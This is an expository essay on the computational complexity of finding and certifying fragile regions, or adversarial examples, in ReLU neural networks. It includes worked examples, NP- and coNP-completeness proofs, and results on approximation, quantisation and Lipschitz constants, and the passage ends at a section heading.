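# Why Fragile Regions in Trained Neural Networks Are Hard to Find

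## What a fragile region is and what finding one means

A fragile region of a trained neural network is a set of inputs, close to normal ones or rare among them, on which the network violates a stated requirement. For example, an image classifier may label almost every photograph correctly but mislabel a few that a person can't tell apart from ones it gets right. Engineers want to find these regions before they rely on a network, and attackers want to find them afterwards. The regions are hard to find because there are far too many possible inputs to try one at a time.

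A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another, such as a score for each label. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by constants called weights, adds up the products and another constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. They then stay fixed, so the trained network is an ordinary mathematical function from n input numbers to m output numbers. Anyone who has the weights and biases therefore has, in principle, everything needed to work out how the network can fail.

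### Small changes to an input

Research on the subject grew quickly after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made image classifiers fail by adding a barely perceptible change to a picture. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's prediction error. The same change often fooled a second network trained on different examples, so it was not an accident of one training run. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that these changes are small but chosen to be the worst possible, and that the network gives its wrong answer with high confidence. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the standard illustration, a picture of a panda that still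 looks like a panda but that the network no longer labels as one.

Calling a change "small" requires a measure of distance, and Izza and Marques-Silva list the usual ones in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. Suppose an image has three pixels with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which are changed to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, 0.3. The l1 distance is the sum of the changes, 0.4. The l2, or Euclidean, distance is about 0.32, and the l0 distance is the number of pixels changed, 2. The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input v contains every input within distance ε of v. Under l∞ this ball is a box, because each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others.

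If κ(x) is the label the classifier gives to x, then an adversarial example for v is any x in the ball with κ(x) ≠ κ(v). The informal definition requires a wrong label, but this one requires a different label, because a program can compare two labels but cannot look up the true one. The two definitions agree if the classifier labels v correctly and ε is so small that the true label cannot change inside the ball. Calculations on the network cannot establish whether ε is that small, because that depends on how much an image can change before its true label does.

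### A network with two units

Most of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Such a unit passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: it computes max(0, z). A ReLU network with one input and two of these units is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = max(0, x − 1) − 2 · max(0, x − 2)

When x is at most 1, both units are off and the output is 0. Between 1 and 2, only the first unit is on, and the output is x − 1. Above 2, both are on, and the output is (x − 1) − 2(x − 2), which simplifies to 3 − x. The graph is flat until x = 1, rises to a peak of 1 at x = 2, and then keeps falling as x increases.

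Each of these three stretches is a linear region, a set of inputs on which the same units are active, so one linear formula (possibly with a constant added) describes the network there. Two units have four possible on/off patterns, but only three occur here because the second unit cannot be on while the first is off. With s units there are up to 2^s patterns. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six conflicting definitions of a linear region in use. Their example network, with two inputs and six hidden units, has seven regions if we count on/off patterns and three under some of the other definitions.

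We now require that the output not exceed 0.9 for any x from 0 to 4. Requirements in this field generally pair a set of inputs with a condition on the output, as *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) sets out. One example is requiring the label to stay the same throughout a perturbation ball. A tester who tries 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 gets outputs of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, all acceptable. But the network violates the requirement at every x strictly between 1.9 and 2.1, and this interval is its fragile region.

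### Five questions about the region

"Finding" a fragile region can mean several things, and a method that does well at one may be useless for another.

1. Does a violating input exist? In the example, yes.
2. Where is one? A concrete violating input is a witness. Here x = 2 will do, with an output of 1.
3. How close is the nearest violation to a given normal input? Starting from 1.5, the output passes 0.9 once x has moved by more than 0.4.
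4. What share of inputs is bad? If x is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 4, the answer is 0.2 out of 4, or 5%. This is also the hit probability, the chance that one random draw lands in the region, and it changes if some inputs are likelier than others.
5. Can anyone prove that a stated set contains no violation? Such a proof is a certificate. None exists for the whole range, but one exists for the inputs from 0 to 1.8: they span two linear regions, and the output is 0 on the first and at most 0.8 on the second.

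The answers can differ sharply. If we tighten the requirement so that the output must stay below 1, the only violation is the point x = 2. Its location is easy to write down, but its share of the inputs is zero, so random draws will essentially never find it.

Witnesses and certificates also differ in what it takes to trust them. Anyone can check the witness x = 2 by running the network once and reading the output, without seeing the weights or knowing how the witness was found. A certificate has to cover every input in the set, so successful runs on sample inputs are not enough. The four good outputs did not rule out the bad interval, and four million might not rule out a narrower one. Even a finite set can be too large to test exhaustively. A black-and-white image of 100 pixels can take 2^100 forms, or about 10^30. A practical certificate therefore has to use the structure of the network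 to cover many inputs at once, as the argument from linear regions did.

Programs that attempt this are called verifiers. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), a verifier can return a proof that the requirement holds, a counterexample, or "inconclusive". Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns a proof or a counterexample. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that complete verifiers scale poorly because their running time grows exponentially, while incomplete ones lose too much precision on deep networks to prove much.

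### Local and global robustness

A classifier is locally robust at an input v, for a radius ε, if every input in the ball around v gets the same label as v. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) explains that this matters in practice because sensors are noisy, and in safety-critical work a change of label can lead to deaths. Global robustness requires the same around every possible input, not just v, so no two inputs within ε of each other get different labels.

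Taken literally, global robustness is impossible for any useful classifier. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that if the inputs are real numbers and the classifier gives at least two different labels, it is not globally robust for any ε above zero. One way to see this is to move from an input with one label to an input with another in steps shorter than ε. The label must change at some step. Their worked example is a classifier with one input, trained on five points, whose label switches at about 0.6946. The nearest training point, 0.7, is locally robust for any radius below about 0.0054, but the switching point itself is not locally robust for any radius above zero.

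A certificate for the ball of radius 0.005 around 0.7 is correct, but it would be a mistake to read it as a statement about the whole classifier. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore go too far when they argue that competition results declaring networks robust are "necessarily incorrect".

Their experiments also show that a search can fail to find a witness even when one must exist. They gave a complete verifier called Marabou two copies of a network and had it search for two nearby inputs with different labels, which the theorem guarantees exist. For one network that reads handwritten digits, Marabou found a pair in under two seconds. For two convolutional networks, it reached the one-hour limit without finding one. A much simpler method should work here. It starts with any two images that have different labels, checks the image halfway between them, keeps the half whose ends still have different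 labels, and repeats. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, four halvings bring the pair within the radius of 0.1 used in those runs. The timeouts therefore reflect the verifier's method and are not evidence that a witness was inherently hard to find.

A workable global robustness requirement must allow labels to change at decision boundaries. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) requires a stable label only where the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, so inputs near a boundary may change label if the network is unsure of them. Each check still has to compare two runs of the network, whereas a local robustness check compares one run with a known label. This limits the size of the networks that can be verified. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that local tools handle networks with thousands of units, while earlier verifiers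 for the confidence-based global property handled at most tens.

### Fragility in the weights

One can also keep the input fixed and disturb the weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists practical causes, including attacks that flip bits in memory, radiation, and analog chips that store each weight only approximately. A fragile region is then a set of weight settings close to the intended ones. In the two-unit network, changing the weight −2 to −1 keeps the output at 1 for every x from 2 upwards, which increases the violations from 5% of the range to more than half. The two kinds of fragility need separate treatment because an uncertain weight multiplies signals that may also be uncertain, which makes the equations nonlinear.

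### What "hard" means

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size n of the instance. A method runs in polynomial time if that number stays below a fixed power of n, up to a constant factor. Exponential growth, such as 2^n, is much faster. At n = 60, n³ is 216,000, while 2^n is larger than the age of the universe in seconds. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time method solves.

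The class NP contains the problems whose yes-answers come with evidence checkable in polynomial time, whether or not anyone knows a fast way to find it. "Does this ReLU network have a violating input?" is such a problem, with the witness as evidence. However, a witness can contain real numbers with endlessly many digits, which nobody could write down. The standard remedy, which Wurm traces to a 1985 theorem, is to supply the list of active units as the evidence instead. Once those are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly find a violating input of manageable length or show that this pattern of active units has none.

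The class coNP contains the problems whose no-answers, rather than yes-answers, have evidence that can be checked quickly. "Is the network safe on every input in this set?" is in coNP because a single unsafe input shows that the answer is no. Whether NP and coNP are the same class is an open question, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* reports that they are widely believed to differ. If they do, then for the hardest problems in coNP, every proof system whose proofs can be checked quickly has some true statements with no short proof. Certificates of safety could then be unavoidably long as well as hard to find.

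A reduction is a fast translation that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer, so a fast method for the second problem also gives a fast method for the first. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. The classic example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the true-or-false variables in a logical formula can be set so that the formula is true. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would solve them all and prove that P equals NP. To prove that fragile inputs are hard to find, theorists translate logical formulas into networks.

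P versus NP remains open, but OpenAI disproved a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the exponential time hypothesis, in October 2026. The hypothesis held that satisfiability requires exponential time, even when each clause has only three variables or negated variables. Fortnow and Gasarch called the result that week's big news on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. Running-time bounds that relied on the hypothesis are no longer justified by it, but NP-completeness does not depend on it.

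All of these classes measure worst-case running time, which is the time taken on the most difficult instance of size n. If P and NP differ, a hardness theorem about networks therefore shows that no fast method succeeds on every network, but not how often training produces a difficult one.

In practice, people search for fragile inputs in three broad ways. Exhaustive search divides the input set into pieces, such as linear regions, and determines whether each piece contains fragile inputs. Gradient search starts from one input and moves it step by step in the direction that most increases a measure of failure. Sampling draws inputs at random and runs the network on each. The first two usually require seeing the network's weights (white-box access), while sampling only requires choosing inputs and seeing outputs (black-box access).

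## Why deciding whether a fragile input exists is NP-complete

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated this theorem in the appendix to *Reluplex*, a paper about a new verifier. Both halves of their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

The theorem is about deciding whether a ReLU network with rational weights has an input that meets one list of linear constraints (for example, each input value lies between 0 and 1) and produces an output that meets another (for example, the output is at least 2.5). To look for a failure, we write it as the output constraint, so that "yes" means that an input that causes the failure exists. The problem is still NP-complete if constraints can be joined by "or" and "not", as Sälzer and Lange (2022)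 explain in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*.

### Membership in NP: guessing the active units

To show that the problem belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as evidence, which can be checked by running it through the network. But this check is fast only if the input is short enough to write down, and they gave no argument that a short one exists. Sälzer and Lange fixed this with the method from the previous section, using a list of the units that are on as evidence instead. If a unit is on, its sum must be at least 0 and its output equals the sum. If it is off, its sum must be at most 0 and its output is 0. These conditions are linear, so a linear program can test the list in polynomial time.

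The two-unit network from the previous section is f(x) = max(0, x − 1) − 2 · max(0, x − 2), with x between 0 and 4, and an output above 0.9 counts as a violation. Guessing that only the first unit is on gives the conditions x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 2. The output is then x − 1, which reaches its largest value of 1 at x = 2, so there is a violation. Guessing that only the second unit is on requires both x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2, so the linear program has no solution. Membership in NP requires only that a correct guess be quick to check, and finding one may still mean going through 2^s guesses for s units.

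This argument also fills the gap in the original proof. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length, so Sälzer and Lange could conclude that every network with a violating input has a violating input of polynomial length. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed bound, so does the number of possible guesses, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many inputs the network has.

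### Translating formulas into networks

The other half of the theorem is that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which a formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. For example, (X1 or X2 or not X3) is false only when X1 and X2 are false and X3 is true.

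Katz and colleagues gave the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computed negation as 1 − x. For a clause whose literals have values q1, q2 and q3, they computed

1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

A clause's score is 1 if at least one of its literals is true and 0 if none is. Without the ReLU, a clause with three true literals would score 3 and could make up for clauses that fail. The network then adds up the clause scores, and the total equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

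Inputs are real numbers, and linear constraints cannot restrict a real number x to the two values 0 and 1, because constraints that allow both also allow everything in between. Katz and colleagues therefore added a pair of units for each input to compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They meant this to allow only values of x close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that it also allows x = 2ε, where both terms are 0, and every other x from 0 to 1.

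This gap is serious because the translation as first published produces a network with a "yes" answer for every formula, including those that no assignment satisfies. When every input is 1/2, each literal is also 1/2, so each clause adds up to 3/2 and gets the full score of 1.

The repair instead requires max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2 to equal 0. The two ReLUs sum to the distance from x to 1/2, so the expression is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues repaired this half in a slightly different way in a later version of their paper. Sälzer and Lange never doubted that the theorem was true.

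### A formula network worked by hand

A more recent construction makes the link between formulas and fragile regions easier to see. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) builds a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. Each input can take any value from 0 to 1.

If ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 are the values of a clause's literals (x for a plain variable, 1 − x for a negated one) and L is their average, the clause contributes

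(2/3) · [max(0, ℓ1 − 1/2) + max(0, ℓ2 − 1/2) + max(0, ℓ3 − 1/2)] − max(0, L − 1/3)

The network's output is the sum of these contributions. For the clause (X1 or X2 or X3), they work out as follows.

| Input | Three literal units, weighted | Fourth unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
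| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

At the corners of the box, a true clause contributes exactly 1/3 and a false one contributes nothing. The fourth unit cancels the surplus when more than one literal is true. A clause's contribution is negative at the midpoint, where Katz and colleagues' original network gave it full value.

Soltanalian proves that the largest output over the whole box is

(m − u) / 3

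where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that any true-or-false assignment leaves unsatisfied. The formula is clearly right if we look only at corners. What needs proof is that no input between the corners does better.

Let δ be the distance from an input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. A literal unit's weighted output, (2/3) · max(0, ℓ − 1/2), always equals (ℓ − δ)/3. We can check this in two cases: if ℓ is below 1/2, then δ = ℓ and both expressions are 0, and otherwise δ = 1 − ℓ and both are (2ℓ − 1)/3. Adding the three literal units and subtracting the fourth unit shows that the clause contributes

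min(L, 1/3) − (δ1 + δ2 + δ3)/3

So each clause contributes a reward of at most 1/3, minus a penalty for every input that is not exactly 0 or 1. We round each input to 0 or 1, with 1/2 going to 1. If rounding makes the clause true, it contributes 1/3 afterwards, and it contributed at most 1/3 before. If rounding makes the clause false, then each ℓ equals its δ, so the reward before rounding was at most (δ1 + δ2 + δ3)/3. The penalty was at least that large, so the clause contributed at most 0 before rounding, and it contributes 0 afterwards. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, so the output reaches its maximum at some corner.

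Soltanalian also checked the formula numerically on 18 random Boolean formulas with 18 to 47 clauses. An optimisation program that did not use the proof found the same maxima, up to rounding error.

We can use the result to tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. Negating or not negating each of three variables gives eight different clauses, and every assignment makes exactly one of them false. For example, (0, 0, 0) makes (X1 or X2 or X3) false, and (1, 0, 0) makes (not X1 or X2 or X3) false. The formula containing all eight clauses is therefore unsatisfiable, and its network never outputs more than 7/3, or about 2.33. If we replace (X1 or X2 or X3) with a copy of one of the other clauses, (0, 0, 0) satisfies all eight clauses and the network's maximum output is 8/3, or about 2.67.

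Suppose we require that the output never exceed 2.5. The network built from the unsatisfiable formula meets this requirement on every input, while the other network violates it on some input. The same construction works for any number of clauses m, with a threshold of (m − 1/2)/3. Writing down the network takes time roughly proportional to the formula's length, so a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a network has a violating input would solve 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

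The fragile region in the satisfiable example is small but has positive volume. Each input occurs in all eight clauses, so the penalties subtract at least 8/3 times the sum of the three inputs' distances from 0. A point can violate the requirement only if that sum is below 1/16, so the region fills less than 0.005% of the box. Every point in the region rounds to the satisfying assignment, so finding a witness means solving the formula.

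Wurm uses a variant with two hidden layers, and its output at each corner is the number of true clauses. Rounding an input to a corner never lowers the output in this variant either.

### Small balls and simple networks

The unit box is a perturbation ball, like those in the usual setting, where an attacker makes a small change to a normal input. Its centre is the point whose coordinates are all 1/2, and its radius is 1/2 in the l∞ distance. Suppose a classifier assigns the label "high" if the formula network's output exceeds the threshold and "low" otherwise. The network outputs −m/6 at the centre, so the centre's label is "low". An adversarial example for the centre exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

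A smaller radius doesn't make the problem easier, because the builder of the network can rescale it. Multiplying the input weights by 50 and adjusting the biases shrinks the box to fit in a ball of radius 0.01. Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example in a given ball is NP-complete, even when the inputs have limited precision, as image pixels do.

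Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) show in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, for any set of allowed inputs that contains a ball, however small. The difficulty therefore comes from the network rather than from the shape of the input set.

The problem is still NP-hard for simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, for networks in which no unit has more than two inputs with non-zero weights, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). These restrictions apply separately. The networks with three weight values, for instance, have eight layers.

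A method that only answers "yes" or "no" can also be used to find a violating input in a formula network. We set X1 to 0 and ask whether a violating input remains. If not, we set X1 to 1. We then do the same for each remaining variable in turn. After n questions, all n variables have values, which form a satisfying assignment.

### Certificates are coNP-complete

A certificate for a formula network proves that its output never exceeds the threshold, and therefore that no assignment satisfies the formula. Certifying safety is thus at least as hard as proving formulas unsatisfiable, which makes it coNP-complete. Marro and Lombardi likewise conclude that proving local robustness, meaning that a ball contains no adversarial example, is coNP-complete.

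Deciding whether a network is safe takes no longer than deciding whether it is unsafe. A polynomial-time program that always answered one question correctly would also settle the other, since a "no" to one is a "yes" to the other. But while every unsafe network has a short witness, nobody knows of a kind of evidence for safety that is always both short and quick to check. None exists if NP and coNP differ. Proving P ≠ NP would not be enough to establish this, because NP and coNP could still be equal.

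Existing tools show the same imbalance. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes safety proofs as trees that mirror the verifier's search. Each branch point splits a case in two, such as a unit being on or off, and each leaf holds a proof that its case contains no violation. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits for the verifier Marabou could be exponential in the number of units.

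Even if one method of proof produces a huge tree, a shorter proof may exist for the same network. For example, the rounding argument and the fact that every assignment fails one clause prove the eight-clause network safe in a few lines. But because deciding whether a network is safe is coNP-complete, probably no method gives a short proof for every safe network.

### Trained networks may be easier

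The networks in these proofs have weights chosen to make them compute a formula, rather than learned through training. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they pick their networks without regard to how likely such networks are to arise naturally. They still expect the result to matter in practice, because trained networks can learn functions as complex as logical formulas. That is a reasonable conjecture, but showing that networks can represent hard formulas does not show that training produces networks that do.

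Almost any trained network has positive and negative weights, which supports Sälzer and Lange's argument that the conditions for hardness "are easily met in practical applications". But their theorem shows only that a class of networks contains hard cases, and most networks in that class could still be easy. Soltanalian's main theorem, on adding random noise to the weights, also starts from networks built out of formulas, and the paper contains no claim about typical trained networks.

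*Reluplex* itself contains evidence that trained networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks from a prototype system that warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which gives about 10^90 on/off patterns. The verifier still proved several properties, such as that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Many of the ReLUs didn't matter for the property being checked, so the verifier rarely had to consider their on and off cases separately. Earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. These results are consistent with the theorem, which is about networks in general and not any particular family of 45. They also don't show that other trained networks of the same size would be as easy to verify.

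### Computers round their numbers

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers in a limited number of bits and round the results. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) showed that the problem remains NP-complete if the weights are already stored in a fixed number format and the constraints are linear. Rounding does not affect the hardness proof, because Sälzer and Lange's network needs only constants such as 0, 1/2 and 1, which ordinary formats represent exactly. The format needs only about log n bits before the point to count n clauses.

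Verification can become harder when the requirement refers to individual bits of the inputs and outputs, as a bit-vector specification does. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that verification is PSPACE-hard for such specifications. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both NP and coNP, and most theorists believe it is larger than either.

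Neither rounding nor richer specifications are enough to explain this increase in difficulty. Some readers attributed it to rounding, and Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the specifications, but the latter's own results show that the problem is still NP-complete with bit-vector specifications and a network already stored in its number format. It becomes PSPACE-complete when the network comes with exact weights and the number of bits is given separately as an ordinary decimal number. A width of 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write, but a single input of that width takes a million bits. A witness can therefore be exponentially longer than the description of the problem, so the usual argument for membership in NP fails.

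Alsmann and colleagues show that polynomial memory is nevertheless enough by processing the numbers one bit at a time, starting from the least significant. At each step, their procedure stores only its position, the carries, the information needed for rounding, and a guess about which units are on. This works for fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of bits after the point, and for floating-point numbers whose exponent has a constant number of bits. If the exponent's length is not constant, adding two numbers can require shifting one of them by exponentially many places, and the procedure would have to store too many bits. The exact complexity of that case is open. It is PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose yes-answers have evidence that a computer can check in exponential time.

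The NP-complete case applies to networks that run on chips with 8-bit or 32-bit numbers. Rounding matters more for what a certificate covers than for the problem's complexity, because a proof about the exact network may fail for the rounded network that actually runs. Alsmann and colleagues cite 2021 work in which this mismatch invalidated formal guarantees.

### The role of P versus NP

Deciding whether a fragile input exists has been proved NP-complete. Concluding that no polynomial-time method works on every network also requires the unproved assumption that P differs from NP. If P equalled NP, polynomial-time methods would exist both for finding a fragile input and for deciding that none exists, although they might still be too slow to use.

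Even if P and NP differ, the theorem leaves room for methods that are slower than polynomial but much faster than trying every case.

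## Approximate answers, few input dimensions and random noise

The NP-completeness theorem is about exact answers for every network, with any number of inputs. Hard networks still exist when an engineer needs only a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest violation, or when the network has only five inputs. They also remain when a little random noise is added to the weights, so the difficulty doesn't depend on exact coincidences among them. Some restricted problems do become easy under these changes.

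### Estimating the distance to the nearest violation

Let r0 be the distance from a normal input to the nearest violating one. A program that certifies a smaller radius r is still useful, and the ratio r0/r measures how far r falls short of r0. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved a limit on this ratio for the l1 distance. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method keeps it below 0.99 ln n on every network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, this limit is about 9.

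Their proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a given collection so that together they contain every element. Earlier work had shown that even approximating the smallest number of sets within that factor is NP-hard. The network has one input u for each of the d sets, and the normal input is all zeros. Each input first passes through

t = max(0, u − 1 + 1/d) − max(0, 1/d − u)

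which is positive only if u exceeds 1 − 1/d. For each element, the network takes the largest t among the sets that contain it. The output is the smallest of these values, so it is positive only if the sets with inputs near 1 cover everything.

For example, with the elements 1 to 4 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, raising the first and third inputs to 1 makes the output positive, at an l1 distance of 2. No single set covers all four elements, so every violation needs at least two inputs above 2/3 and lies more than 4/3 away. In general, if there are d sets and the smallest cover uses r of them, the distance to the nearest violation is between r(1 − 1/d) and r. These bounds are almost equal when d is large, so a good estimate of the distance is also a good estimate of r.

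Weng and colleagues count each "largest of" or "smallest of" operation as one neuron. Building these operations from ReLUs makes the network polynomially larger, so for a pure ReLU network the argument supports some constant times ln n, but not necessarily 0.99 ln n.

Formula networks lead to a stronger conclusion, so the exact constant matters little. We can shrink the box of a formula network so that a satisfying assignment produces a violation within 0.0001 of the normal input. Two extra ReLUs per input can hold its value at the edge of the small box when the input moves outside it. We then add one unit that causes a violation only after the first input has moved by more than 0.1. In the l∞ distance, the nearest violation is within 0.0001 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 0.1 away if not. A method that always kept the ratio below 1,000 would therefore solve satisfiability. Smaller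 boxes give the same result for larger factors and for the other distances.

These results concern guarantees that hold for every network, and a method without such a guarantee can still do well on a particular network. On small networks, where the verifier Reluplex could compute the exact distance, the fast bounds of Weng and colleagues were within a factor of 2 to 3 of that distance and took less than a ten-thousandth of the time to compute. For networks too large for an exact method, nobody can directly measure how close the bounds are to the exact distance.

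### Lipschitz constants

Another way to get a certificate is to bound how quickly the output can change. The Lipschitz constant L of a network f is the largest value of

|f(x) − f(y)| / (distance from x to y)

over all pairs of different inputs. If the output at a normal input is below its limit by a margin g, no input closer than g/L can violate the requirement.

The two-unit network from the first section has slopes 0, 1 and −1 on its three linear regions, so its Lipschitz constant L is 1. At x = 1.5 its output is 0.5, which is 0.4 below the limit of 0.9. L = 1 therefore certifies every input within 0.4, which is exactly the distance to the nearest violation. A cruder method adds the sizes of the units' slopes, 1 and 2, and ignores that one slope is negative. It gives L ≤ 3 and certifies a radius of only 0.13.

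With several inputs, the network has a list of slopes on each region, one per input. The Lipschitz constant is the size of the largest such list. Size means Euclidean length for the l2 distance, the sum of the absolute slopes for l∞, and the largest absolute slope for l1. Finding the largest list is difficult because a network can have exponentially many regions.

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing L exactly for the l2 distance is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 that with two hidden layers and the l1 or l∞ distance, even approximating L within a factor of about N^(1−ε) is NP-hard. Here N is the length of the network's description, and ε can be any number above zero. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) includes both results and extends the exact one to all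 the usual distances.

For networks with two hidden layers, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant to within any factor unless P equals NP. The proof takes a network f with one hidden layer, for which it is NP-hard to decide whether the output is ever positive, and passes the output through one more ReLU. If f is never positive, the new network always outputs 0 and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive. An estimate that is correct to within any factor must be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so computing one is also NP-hard.

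This argument depends on the fact that when L is zero, any estimate that is correct to within a multiplicative factor must also be zero. It doesn't show that estimating L to within a fixed amount, such as 0.1, is hard.

### Networks with few inputs

The hardness proof in the previous section does not apply to networks with a small, fixed number of inputs, because a formula network needs one input per variable. Such networks also have far fewer linear regions than possible on/off patterns. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a straight line, so 100 units divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, although they have 2^100 possible patterns. With ten inputs, the maximum number of regions is about 2 × 10^13.

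Froese and colleagues describe how to go through all the regions. The method cuts the input space wherever a unit in the first hidden layer switches. Within each piece the first layer is linear, so the units of the second layer again switch along straight boundaries and cut the piece further. After the last hidden layer, the method solves a linear program in every piece. For d inputs and ℓ layers (ℓ − 1 hidden layers and an output layer) of at most n units each, the running time is

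n^((ℓ−1)d)

times a polynomial in the length of the network's description. This is polynomial if d and ℓ are fixed, but the exponent grows with both. For five inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units, n^((ℓ−1)d) is 50^10, or about 10^17.

We would prefer a method whose exponent does not depend on d. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some method solves it in f(d) · N^c steps, where N is the length of the instance, c is a constant and f can be any function. For N = 1,000 and d = 10, 2^d · N² is about 10^9, while N^d is 10^30.

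Theorists use a class of problems called W[1] to show that a problem is probably not fixed-parameter tractable. The standard example in W[1] is finding a clique of size k, a set of k nodes in a graph that are all joined to one another. Trying every set of k nodes takes about n^k steps in a graph of n nodes. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter method for it would yield one for every problem in W[1]. Theorists usually assume that some problems in W[1] have no fixed-parameter method, written FPT ≠ W[1]. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, because it implies P ≠ NP but nobody has proved the converse.

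Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. They translate a version of the clique problem into this question. In that version, each node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The resulting network needs only k inputs, however many nodes the graph has.

The translation gives each node a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 have this property. Each input selects a node of one colour by taking that node's number as its value. The output is a sum of narrow spikes of height 1, each built from three ReLUs:

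- For each colour, there is a spike wherever that colour's input is within 1/8 of the number of one of its nodes.
- For each pair of colours, there is a spike wherever the sum of the two inputs is within 1/4 of the sum for two nodes joined by an edge.

Suppose the red nodes are 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21, and that edges join 1 to 8, 1 to 13 and 8 to 13. At the input (1, 8, 13), all three colours and all three pairs contribute 1, so the output is 6. If we remove the edge between 8 and 13, no clique remains and the output never exceeds 5, because exceeding 5 would require a positive contribution from every colour and every pair. The colour spikes would fix one node per colour, and because all the sums are different, the pair spikes could all contribute only if those nodes were joined.

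In general, the largest output is k + k(k−1)/2 if the clique exists and at most k + k(k−1)/2 − 1 if it does not. If we subtract this second number from the output, the result is positive for some input exactly when the clique exists. A small adjustment that adds one input also removes all the biases.

More layers make the problem harder. With h hidden layers, it is hard for W[h], a larger class that theorists believe is harder than W[1]. With no limit on depth, it is NP-hard even for a network with a single input, because one number can hold many choices as its digits. For example, 472 can represent the choices 4, 7 and 2. One hidden layer extracts the leading digit by counting how many of 100, 200, ..., 900 the input has reached, and later layers extract the others in the same way. The rest of the network then checks the choices. A small number of inputs therefore guarantees a polynomial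 running time only if the depth is also limited.

### Networks that compute convex functions

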